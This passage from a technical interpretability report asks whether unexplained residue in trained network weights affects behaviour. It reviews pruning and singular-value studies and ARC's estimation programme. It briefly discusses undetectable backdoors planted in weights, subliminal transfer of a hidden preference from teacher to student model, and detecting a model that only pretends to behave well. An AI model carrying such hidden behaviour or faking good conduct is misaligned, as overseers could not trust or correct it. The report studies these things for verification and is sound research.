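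It also shows why a random residue might do little. Take the 400 by 100 matrix from the first section, with random entries of standard deviation 0.05, and an input of length 1 chosen independently of it. Each output is typically about 0.05 in size, and the largest of the 400 is about 0.16. An input of the same length chosen to match one row would produce about 0.5 at that row's output.

But this argument holds only if the residue is independent of the training data and the rest of the network. Gradient noise and memorized answers both depend on the training data. Leftover initialization doesn't, but the other layers were trained with it in place and may now rely on it.

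### Filtering out the bulk

The strongest case that the residue has no effect comes from image classifiers. In *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) set singular values to zero one by one, from the smallest up, and measured accuracy. In one convolutional layer of a small network, they could remove about 90% of the singular values before training accuracy fell sharply. Test accuracy also depended only on the largest values, and the same was true in the AlexNet and VGG19 layers they tested.

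The results changed when some of the training labels were shuffled, which forced the networks to memorize wrong answers. With entirely random labels, removing only 30% of the singular values from the same convolutional layer sharply reduced training accuracy. The memorized labels were mostly stored in the middle of the spectrum, in directions whose singular vectors still looked random. A test for randomness would have classified those directions as noise, though the network's answers on its training images depended on them.

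In fully connected networks trained with 40% of the labels shuffled, deleting about 90% of the singular values raised accuracy on new images by up to 2.5%. Staats and colleagues also corrected the values they kept, because a random bulk pushes large singular values upwards, as in the earlier 400 by 100 example. Doing both raised accuracy by up to 6%.

These gains depended on how the networks were trained. When training continued long after the network had fitted every label, filtering never helped, and accuracy began to fall after fewer deletions. The researchers interpret this as the learned rule mixing with the noise. Filtering a downloaded, pretrained VGG19 slightly improved accuracy on the images used to choose the cutoff, but not on a separate test set.

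The deleted part may not have been a residue. The implied explanation, that only the largest singular values matter, is short but doesn't describe how the network recognizes anything. Still, a better explanation would probably also need those large values, so its residue would overlap heavily with the deleted part.

*The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) reports that language models can answer some questions more accurately after a single weight matrix is replaced with a version that keeps only its largest singular values. On questions about facts, such as an actress's mother tongue, doing this in one layer of the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J raised accuracy from 13.3% to 24.1% without further training. The model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) on its training text rose from 4.8 to 5.0 when the reduced matrix was the first in a feedforward layer.

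Deleting the small singular values nearly doubled the accuracy, so they were not inert by the definition above, although people sometimes cite this result as evidence that they are useless noise. They also had structure. When Sharma and colleagues kept only the small singular values, the model answered with common words such as "of" or with a wrong answer of the right kind. The small values had apparently been adding competing answers, and deleting them helped mostly on facts that appeared less often in the training data.

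The improvement also depended on Sharma and colleagues trying many combinations of matrix, layer and amount of reduction, and keeping the one that helped most. Similar reductions in early feedforward layers made the model worse. Their result shows that some matrices in a language model contain harmful components, but we can't infer from it how reducing a typical matrix would affect the model.

### Pruning with the Marchenko-Pastur law

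*Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* tests a related idea on modern image models. The simplest method in the comparison deletes the smallest weights without using random matrix theory. Another applies the theory directly, fitting the Marchenko-Pastur law to each matrix and removing the part below the law's upper edge. The paper's own method uses the fit only to decide how much each layer can lose. It first deletes too many weights, then restores the most useful ones.

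The table shows the accuracy of one vision transformer with about 86 million parameters. It classified 85.11% of test images correctly before pruning.

| Weights removed | Smallest weights | Direct Marchenko-Pastur | Delete and restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.16% | 85.14% | 84.98% |
| 30% | 84.46% | 84.55% | 84.55% |
| 50% | 81.67% | 82.57% | 83.27% |
| 70% | 67.44% | 71.53% | 77.94% |

When 10% of the weights are removed, the choice of method hardly matters. The Marchenko-Pastur fit becomes useful when half are removed, but the direct method still loses 2.5 points at that level, and the paper doesn't claim that everything below the edge is noise. Results varied across other models, though larger ones tended to lose less accuracy. With half their weights removed, a ResNet50 dropped from 76.13% to 75.76% and a large ConvNeXt from 86.72% to 85.33%, while the smallest transformer fell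 from 72.21% to 67.74%. For these models, the researchers deleted the smallest weights at low levels of pruning and switched to the restoring method at higher ones.

All these networks were trained for one more pass through the data after each round of pruning, which could repair the damage. The results therefore show only that a network can work without those weights after some adjustment. Showing that the weights were inert would require measuring accuracy before any retraining. The method also mostly deletes individual matrix entries, each of which usually contains a bit of the bulk and a bit of every learned pattern.

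The paper's theory bears more directly on residues. Suppose training minimizes the loss plus a penalty $\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2$, and the residue is perpendicular to the rest of the matrix (the products of their matching entries add up to zero). Shrinking $R$ by a small fraction $h$ lowers the penalty by about $2\lambda h\lVert R\rVert_F^2$. If training has really reached a minimum, the loss must rise by the same amount, or else shrinking $R$ would be an improvement. The paper turns this into a bound: if shrinking the residue can raise the loss by at most $hB$, then

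$$2\lambda\lVert R\rVert_F^2 \le B$$

So a completely inert residue can't remain in a network that has finished training under weight decay. But with $\lambda = 0.0005$ and a residue of norm 4.4, the left-hand side is about 0.02, so a residue of that size may have only a small effect. The argument also ignores gradient noise, which keeps adding errors while decay removes them. And it barely applies to the Max-of-K networks, because weight decay at the default setting would hardly have had time to affect them.

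### Small singular values in language models

In *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024), Staats, Thamm and Rosenow reached a different conclusion about transformers than they had reached about image classifiers. They sorted the singular values of each matrix in the 410-million-parameter Pythia language model into tenths. They then deleted one tenth at a time from all matrices of one type, such as the query matrices, and measured the rise in perplexity on text from books.

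Deleting the largest tenth always did the most damage. In the two feedforward matrices of each block, though, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting a tenth from the middle. The attention-output matrices, which process what the attention heads have collected, were much less sensitive overall. In the block examined most closely, the attention-output matrix also had a spectrum that stayed within the Marchenko-Pastur range.

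The feedforward matrices aren't square, and this probably explains why their smallest singular values matter. A random 400 by 100 matrix has no singular values much below 0.5, so a value of 0.1 in a trained matrix of that shape would be as unusual as one of 3. It would mean that training had weakened the matrix's response to one input direction. If the inputs are 20 times larger in that direction than in others, it still contributes more to the output than a direction with a singular value of 1, so deleting it could do harm.

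Staats and colleagues found some support for this. They compared the input directions tied to each matrix's singular values with the main directions in which its inputs vary. In a feedforward matrix of BERT, an older language model, the two sets matched well for the largest and smallest singular values and poorly for those in between. The smallest singular values in these matrices therefore belong to learned structure rather than the random bulk, and deleting singular values from the smallest up removes that structure first.

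Staats and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy, but deleting them afterwards reduced it sharply. They conclude that small singular values become important during fine-tuning. That may be right, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the model that lost these values before fine-tuning could learn to compensate, as the pruned image models could.

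Their appendix has the closest thing to a test of leftover initialization. They trained two small image classifiers of the same shape. One trained normally and reached 53.5% accuracy. The other reached 46% with its first two layers frozen at their random initial weights. They then deleted singular values from the first two layers of both networks until 80% of the values' sum was gone. The normal network still got 50% right, but the partly frozen one fell to random guessing.

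The frozen layers were never trained, so they have no structure by any definition, yet the network can't work without them because the trained layers learned to use their random output. If the deletions started with the smallest values, a random square matrix would have kept only about a tenth of its directions and lost most of the signal.

But a frozen layer is a poor model for most residues, because it has no learned part for the network to rely on instead. In the normal network, the same two layers had learned strong patterns, and deleting singular values that made up 80% of the total lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points. This suggests that random weights matter less when a layer has learned something stronger. In a related test, the researchers trained a network so that its weights barely moved. Deleting the smallest 20% of its singular values clearly reduced its accuracy, while the same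 deletion made almost no difference to a normally trained network.

### Memorized facts in flat directions

Leftover initialization survives best in flat directions of the loss. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that language models also store much of their memorized text and many facts in these directions.

A direction can be flat on average but steep for a few inputs. If a direction has a curvature of 10 on one training example in 1,000 and zero on the rest, its average curvature is 0.01. A direction with a curvature of 1 on every example has an average 100 times higher. At the earlier examples' learning rate of 0.01, the first direction would still keep 37% of its initial value after 10,000 steps, so it could contain both leftover initialization and part of what the network memorized.

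To find such directions, Merullo and colleagues used a standard approximation. They collected the inputs $x$ that enter a matrix and the gradients $g$ of the loss with respect to its outputs, and computed the main directions of each. A component of the matrix that reads the $j$th input direction and writes the $i$th output direction then has a curvature of about

$$\lambda_i\,\mu_j$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average squared size of the inputs in that direction and $\lambda_i$ the average squared size of the gradients in theirs. They kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the three feedforward matrices in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model.

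Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9% of a set of memorized passages from its training data word for word. Afterwards it could continue only 3.4%. On memorized historical quotations, which the researchers hadn't used to choose the edit, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Score after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
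| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93% to 99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3% to 16% |

In a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. On factual questions, accuracy fell most for rarer facts. It fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies but barely changed for the largest cities of countries.

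Deleting the components raised perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84, an increase of about 0.18 in the loss, so they had an effect even on average. Merullo and colleagues chose them by curvature and had no explanation of the matrices to subtract, so the components weren't a residue in the usual sense. But an explanation built from mechanisms that many inputs share would probably leave out much of the same material. A researcher who then tested only logical reasoning would wrongly conclude that the leftovers did nothing.

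It is less clear what the flat directions contain apart from memorized text. The drop in arithmetic performance could mean that the model had memorized sums, or that it does arithmetic with precise mechanisms it uses for few other inputs. The researchers say they can't tell which from their results.

The same method worked on an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images. Before the edit, the classifier gave the memorized wrong label to 81.6% of those images. Afterwards, it gave the memorized label to 3.5% and the correct label to 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. This matches what Staats and colleagues found in 2022 by deleting singular values.

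The results on rare facts are harder to reconcile with those from GPT-J, where deleting small singular values helped most with information that was less common in the training data. The two studies used different models, deleted different components and had different aims. Sharma and colleagues searched for the edit that most improved accuracy, whereas Merullo and colleagues searched for one that stopped recitation. A model may well contain some components that obscure rare facts, which the first search would find, and others that store them, which the second would find.

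### Subliminal learning

Random-looking weights that can store facts might also carry a hidden preference from one model to another. Research on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, may seem to suggest this. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher model with a strong preference for cats that writes sequences of numbers, and a student model that trains only on those numbers. The student sometimes comes to prefer cats as well.

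A shared starting point helps because it makes the same changes in weights have the same effects. Suppose teacher and student start from identical weights, and the teacher's weights have since changed by a small amount $\delta$. On any input, their outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A gradient step that makes the student imitate the teacher, with squared error as the loss, changes its weights by $\alpha J^{\top}J\delta$. The overlap between this change and $\delta$ is

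$$\alpha\,\delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\delta = \alpha\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So imitating the teacher on any inputs, even irrelevant ones, never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, and usually moves it closer. If the student had started from different weights, its $J$ would be different and the overlap could be negative. In the experiments of Nief and colleagues, the teacher had the same weights as the student and got its preference from a prompt, so the calculation applies only roughly.

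The student has its starting weights before it trains on the numbers, so the preference must be in the update that training makes to them. The starting weights aren't random either, because they come from a fully trained language model. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that freezes the original matrices and learns a small update with only a few nonzero singular values. One of their students, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals before training. After training with an update of at most 32 nonzero singular values, it mentioned them in 50.4%. With a limit of 512, the figure was 10.3%, and when the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

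When subliminal learning occurred with fewer than 64 singular values, the strongest direction in the update was enough to reproduce most of it. This is almost the opposite of a behaviour hidden in a random-looking bulk. But the experiments do illustrate how much the choice of inputs matters. The student that mentioned wolves in half of its answers did so in only 12.9% when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction from its training. Testing only without that instruction would have made the update appear to do very little.

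Cryptographic work has shown that, under standard assumptions, someone who controls training can plant hidden behaviour in weights that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. This doesn't show that ordinary training ever hides behaviour this way.

### Differences between layers, measures and inputs

The findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the experiments deleted different things. In Pythia, the bulk appears mostly inert in the attention-output matrices but not in the feedforward matrices. In the image classifiers, the bulk mattered little in layers that had learned strong patterns and a great deal in layers that had learned almost nothing. A result from one matrix is therefore weak evidence about another, even within the same model.

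Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in what studies measure and which inputs they use. Removing the residue can raise a network's accuracy on new images while erasing every wrong label it had memorized. It can also leave a language model's reasoning intact but make the model unable to recall who runs a company. Researchers who want to show that a residue has no effect should therefore test rare facts, exact recitation and arithmetic, and should do so before any retraining.

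Most of these experiments chose what to delete by its singular value, size or curvature. There is less evidence about residue in the strict sense, meaning what remains after subtracting an explanation. Removing the leftover from the full decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues raised a small language model's loss by 0.01, and removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights from another small model raised its loss by about the same amount. Both figures are averages over many tokens, so a rise of 0.01 could mean that every prediction got slightly worse, or that one token in 500 became about 150 times less likely while the others didn't change.

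In the Max-of-K network with seed 123, the attention residue changes the difference between two keys' scores by at most 1.85, or about 0.33 after division by $\sqrt{32}$. Removing the residue changes the ratio of attention between two tokens by a factor of at most 1.4. One step in the key changes that ratio by a factor of about 3.3, so the largest number still gets more attention than any other single token.

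Removing the residue could still change the answers for a few sequences. If the largest number is 41 and the other three are all 40, the 41 gets about 52% of the attention, and in the worst case removing the residue would lower that to about 44%. Whether the answer then changes depends on the rest of the network. Running these networks on every possible sequence takes little compute, so anyone with the weights could remove the residue and see which answers change, if any. The random-replacement test on the same network measured the size of the residue's errors but not their effect on the answers.

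## How a proof can account for the residue

The Max-of-K networks are small enough to test on every input, with and without their residue. Larger networks have far too many inputs for that, so researchers who want a guarantee can instead bound the residue's worst possible effect, estimate its probable effect, or retrain the network until hardly any residue is left.

### Bounding the worst case

A worst-case bound doesn't depend on where the residue came from, so no later discovery about the network can overturn it. It would hold even if someone had planted hidden behaviour in the weights that no efficient test could detect. A weak bound can also reveal a real gap in an explanation, as it did for the 45 rearrangement networks that turned out to work differently.

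The main objection is that ruling out structure takes a lot of computation, even when there is no structure to find. Suppose one matrix writes only to the first ten dimensions of a vector, and the next matrix reads only from the last ten. Their product is zero, and the proof is short because it only needs to list which dimensions each matrix uses. The product of two random matrices stays small because each entry is a sum of many positive and negative terms that mostly cancel. No simpler fact explains the cancellation, so a proof has to add up the terms. Studying each matrix separately doesn't help, because rotating one of them leaves its norm and singular values unchanged but could turn a product in which the errors cancel into one in which they add up.

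The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the Max-of-K work, sees this as a general feature of mathematics. One of ARC's examples is the number π. Mathematicians expect each digit to make up a tenth of its decimal expansion, but nobody has proved it. A theorem by Gregory Chaitin from the 1970s gives an extreme case. Counting shows that fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more, so nearly all strings lack structure. But with any fixed set of consistent axioms, we can prove that a particular string can't be shortened that much in only finitely many cases.

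Accounting for the attention residue exactly takes a modest amount of compute. Multiplying out the four remainders takes about 230,000 multiplications, compared with about 6,000 operations to read their entries once. But a deeper network has nonlinear layers between its matrices, so they can't simply be multiplied together, and the exact alternative is to run the network on every input.

Researchers also have to write these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle for larger models. The paper discusses building the proof from a sparse crosscoder instead, an auxiliary model that describes a network's activity with a small number of features at a time. This could automate part of the work, but a crosscoder reproduces the activity only approximately, and the paper reports worse reconstructions in deeper layers. The proof would have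 to bound those errors as a new residue.

### The presumption of independence

The alternative is to treat unexplained parts as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe this as a default for estimating products. If we know nothing about how $X$ and $Y$ are related, we guess that

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

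Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random whole number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. Calculating the probability that $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime is very difficult, but treating the two events as independent gives $1/(\ln N)^2$. Near 10,000, that is about 1 in 85, so we would expect about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. There are actually four, but an error of this size could be due to chance.

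The estimate can also fail more seriously because it ignores relationships between the numbers. The same argument gives the same estimate for prime pairs of the form $x$ and $x+1$, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues therefore call this kind of reasoning defeasible, meaning that a conclusion stands only until someone points out a relationship it ignored. For twin primes, accounting for all the known relationships raises the estimate by about 30%.

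They would like to turn this into a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. Among other conditions, the program should accept ordinary proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments and presume independence by default. In 2022 they knew of no program that met all their conditions. Presuming independence everywhere is easy to program but can be badly wrong. For one small circuit of logic gates, it gives a 47% chance that the output is 1. The true chance is 25%, and the estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input.

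A valid argument can make a guess worse. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each either 1 or −1, and we know nothing else about them. Our best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that $A = 1$ raises the guess to 1, but if $B$ and $C$ are both −1, the sum is −1 and the earlier guess was closer. Someone who chose which arguments to present could mislead the program this way.

### An average-case estimate for the Max-of-K residue

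The attention residue shows how much less work an estimate can take than a bound. The calculation below is original to this report and uses averages over the 151 networks.

Take two of the remainders, $X$ and $Y$, with singular values $\sigma_i$ and $\tau_j$. If $X$ writes along the directions $v_i$ and $Y$ reads along the directions $u_j$, then

$$\lVert XY\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i,j}\sigma_i^2\,\tau_j^2\,(v_i\cdot u_j)^2$$

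The worst case is that the strongest directions coincide. But two unrelated directions in 32 dimensions have a squared overlap of 1/32 on average, so if $X$ and $Y$ are independently oriented, the norm of their product is about $\lVert X\rVert_F\lVert Y\rVert_F/\sqrt{32}$. The four remainders meet in three places, so we divide by $\sqrt{32}$ three times:

$$\lVert R\rVert_F \approx \frac{9.92\times4.43\times4.36\times9.85}{32^{3/2}} \approx \frac{1{,}890}{181} \approx 10.4$$

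The measured average is 13.1. The estimate is about 20% too low, while the bound computed from the same four norms is 1,890, about 144 times the measured average. Both can be computed in only one pass over the entries of the four matrices.

We can estimate the largest row difference in the same way. A norm of 10.4 spread over 4,096 entries makes a typical entry about 0.16. In a 64 by 64 matrix of independent normal numbers, the largest difference within a row is usually a little over six times the typical entry, which gives about 1.0 here. The true average is 1.99, so this estimate is worse than the previous one, but it is still much closer than the corresponding bound of 2,670.

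Part of the gap between 10.4 and 13.1 may arise because the researchers had already removed the strongest direction from each matrix. If neighbouring matrices lost the same direction, their remainders meet in 31 dimensions instead of 32, and the estimate rises to 10.9. Chance is unlikely to explain the rest of the gap in an average over 151 networks, so training probably aligned the remainders slightly.

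None of this is a proof. Someone could align four rank-one matrices with exactly these norms so that their product had a norm of 1,890. The estimate would still be 10.4, because it depends only on the norms.

In a draft also published by ARC, Gabriel Wu estimates the accuracy of a Max-of-K network. His method roughly follows the cubic proof of Gross and colleagues but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds. This was a fairly easy test, because the cubic proof already guaranteed 95.3% accuracy on average. Estimating accuracy without multiplying out the attention matrix would be a harder test.

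### Surprise accounting

An estimate that anyone can overturn by finding more structure needs some standard for when to stop looking. ARC proposes surprise accounting, which measures an explanation in bits:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first term counts how many things had to work out for no apparent reason, such as gates that happened to match. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. An outcome with probability $p$ under the explanation adds $\log_2(1/p)$ bits.

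ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE on all 256 possible combinations. With no explanation, each output is a coin flip and takes one bit to specify, for a total of 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR gate takes one bit and makes TRUE 75% likely, which lowers the total to about 107. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half. Checking this takes 23 bits and makes the output certain, so the total falls to 23.

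The search can stop when the total matches the amount of optimization that went into producing the behaviour. By this standard, a list of the exceptions is a good enough explanation of memorized random labels if nothing shorter exists. The particular values left over from initialization need little explanation, because normally nobody picks a random seed for its results. The way training adapted to those values might need explaining, though.

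### Random networks as a base case

ARC has made the most progress on networks whose weights are entirely random. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a particular fully connected network over normally distributed inputs, without running the network. The usual method, sampling, runs the network on many random inputs and averages the results.

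The method passes a summary of the data through the network, layer by layer. The summary consists of cumulants: the average of each neuron, the covariance of each pair, and higher-order terms that measure how far the neurons' joint distribution is from normal. A weight matrix changes the cumulants by an exact formula. The method approximates the nonlinearity with a series of polynomials and drops the later terms.

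The first layer is easy to work out by hand. A neuron with weights $w$ receives a normally distributed number with standard deviation $\lVert w\rVert$. Setting the negative values to zero leaves an average of

$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\lVert w\rVert$$

Each neuron in the next layer sums many such outputs, so its input is close to normal, and the higher cumulants correct for the difference. Leaving out cumulants above some order $K$ is a form of the presumption of independence, because it assumes that groups of more than $K$ neurons have no special relationship.

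This assumption works well in wide random networks. With $n$ neurons in each layer, the mean squared error falls as $1/n^K$. To reach a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, while the best version of the new method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. The proof of this covers polynomial nonlinearities, a fixed number of layers and a small enough error.

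Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, its best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did for the same number of operations. With four layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the versions that included fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. The method was particularly good at rare events. It estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as many operations as 5,695 samples would need, and that many samples would usually contain no such event. These comparisons count operations, not running time, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

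ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the wider plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so estimating random networks is part of the base case. The inductive step would update the estimate's supporting information after each training step to reflect what the network learned. ARC expects this to be much harder, because training can make particular high-order relationships important, and the current method would drop them.

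One idea is to split trained weights into a structured part, selected because it lowers the loss, and a random part. These correspond to the explanation and the residue, and the split works only if the residue is random. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes partial progress on very wide networks with one hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. The original method isn't expected to work even in this case, because the largest cumulants may no longer be the low-order ones.

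The same post states the conjecture behind the programme, the matching sampling principle. Roughly, every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling can in the same time. The explanation could be as incomprehensible to people as the weights. In the more practical version, a second program builds the explanation during training and takes about as long as the training.

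### Tiny trained networks

The models in ARC's *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and they show how hard trained weights are to explain even in very small networks. ARC has spent most of its time on a family of networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

| Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
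|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | About 99.99% | Full |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

The smallest network effectively multiplies each of its two inputs by a coefficient and subtracts the results to compare them. In part of its input range, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. This mismatch is the residue, and it causes all of the network's errors. They occur only when the inputs are almost the same, about once in $2\pi\times2{,}048 \approx 13{,}000$ cases. ARC found this rate with a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

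The same approach, which checks each region of the input separately, would take far too long for the 432-parameter network. ARC worked out what 5 of the network's 16 neurons do. They mostly track the largest number seen so far, leaving out one recent number. Most of the other 11 are more densely connected, and the approximation errors grow for more complex neurons. ARC hasn't been able to use this partial understanding to produce an estimate of the network's accuracy that is competitive with sampling, and would consider doing so a major breakthrough.

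The best average-case results are for networks with hundreds of thousands of random weights, and the method doesn't yet extend to a trained network with only 432 weights. The weights in that network that ARC can't explain probably contribute much to its performance, so there is little reason to presume that they are random.

### Objections to ARC's programme

A former ARC researcher has argued that the programme lacks a way to decide what needs explaining. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the outside world, so an explanation of the model has to accept this as a brute fact. But if the explanation also accepts "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it can't be used to detect a model that is only pretending. The search for explanations might also waste effort on connections the model never learned, such as deriving the theory of gravity because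 the model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth.

ARC replied in 2026 that its plans had changed. It now intends to explain everything that is purely computational and to accept brute facts only about the data. It prefers the simplest such facts, which counts against accepting that a model always behaves well, because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself. The explanation no longer has to include unimportant, unstructured details, because the estimating program can work them out when a question depends on them. This answers the objection in principle, but ARC hasn't yet shown that it works on a trained network of any size.

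Another critic thought that no single theory would combine logical proof and statistical estimation, but later changed his mind. A circuit might always output 0 partly because of a theorem and partly because some of its gates behave like random ones, so a complete explanation would need both proof and estimation. He still expects the most ambitious versions to fail, since cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour from anyone without a secret key. ARC's conjecture partly allows for this by giving the explainer access to the whole training process, which an outsider with only the final weights would lack.

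### Training the residue away

If an explanation covers the important parts of a network, developers could train the network to match it more closely. One way is to apply weight decay towards the explanation $E$ instead of towards zero:

$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha g - \alpha\mu\,(W-E)$$

Here $\mu$ sets the strength of the pull. Consider one weight in the residue whose best value for the task is $r$, in a direction with curvature $h$. Under plain gradient descent it settles at

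$$\frac{h}{h+\mu}\,r$$

With $\mu = 0.1$, a weight in a steep direction ($h = 10$) keeps 99% of its value, while one in a flat direction ($h = 0.001$) keeps only 1%. The method therefore mostly removes weights that have little effect on the loss.

This could help a lot with Max-of-K. The crudest bound on the attention residue was equivalent to 387 steps of the key. Because the bound is proportional to both the query and key remainders, shrinking each to 5% of its original size would reduce the bound to about one step. If the gradient didn't restore them, that would take 3,000 more training steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and a strength of 1, as many as the original training used. Researchers could then run the new network on every sequence to check that it still worked.

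The main objection is that the resulting guarantee applies to a different network. To extend it to the original, someone would have to bound the difference between the two, and that difference is the residue they were trying to avoid. This matters to anyone who wants to know what the original does or how it came to do it, but not to a developer who is willing to use the new network instead.

Retraining can also erase behaviour that has little effect on the average loss. At $\mu = 0.1$, a weight that matters for only a few examples, with an average curvature of 0.01, would lose about 91% of its value. A language model could lose memorized facts this way while its average loss barely changed.

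Existing experiments test only parts of this idea. Researchers retrained the pruned image models, but did not train them towards an explanation. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues trained a small network directly on their calculated estimates, so that it learned to imitate a random teacher without any sampled inputs. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because their estimates are reliable only for random weights.

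In AlgZoo, ARC built clean networks by hand. For two numbers, the hand-built network computes their difference exactly and never makes a mistake. For three, it is right 99.99% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the trained one. For ten, it reaches 99%, but it uses 22 neurons instead of the trained network's 16, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to any in the hand-built one. Someone who studied only the hand-built network would learn a good way to do the task, but not why the trained network fails on nearly 5% of sequences.

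### How the origin affects the choice

Leftover initialization gives the best grounds for an average-case estimate, because a random number generator produced the values without any reference to the task. In the Max-of-K networks, it would be enough if this were true of the query and key remainders. For a matrix $Q$ whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance $s^2$, and any fixed matrices $X$ and $Y$,

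$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert XQY\rVert_F^2 = s^2\,\lVert X\rVert_F^2\,\lVert Y\rVert_F^2$$

Applying this once to the query remainder and once to the key remainder gives 10.4 again, however much structure the embeddings contain. The weak point is the assumption that the embeddings are fixed. They changed during training while the initial query and key weights were in place, so they may have adapted to those weights, which could be why the measured norm is somewhat higher.

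Gradient noise needs more care because its size varies with curvature, and because errors in different entries come from the same training examples and so are correlated. An estimate should use variances measured from twin runs instead of assuming that every entry is equally noisy. In steep directions, developers can also remove much of the noise by averaging the weights over the last part of training, which usually changes the network less than retraining it towards an explanation would.

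Memorized answers depend on the training examples, so a proof that assumes they are unrelated to the input fails on exactly the inputs the network memorized. A guarantee that covers those inputs has to list the exceptions or bound them in the worst case. If the network learned a rule that only looks random, it is better to find the rule, as researchers did for the secondary frequencies in modular addition. If someone might have tampered with the weights, only a worst-case bound is safe, unless there is a trustworthy record of the training.

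For the Max-of-K networks, this suggests treating the query and key remainders as random while using the actual embeddings. The comparison with the saved initial weights would show whether that is reasonable. If the correlation were close to zero, the estimate of 10.4 might still be roughly right, but the only reason to trust it would be that nobody had found a pattern.
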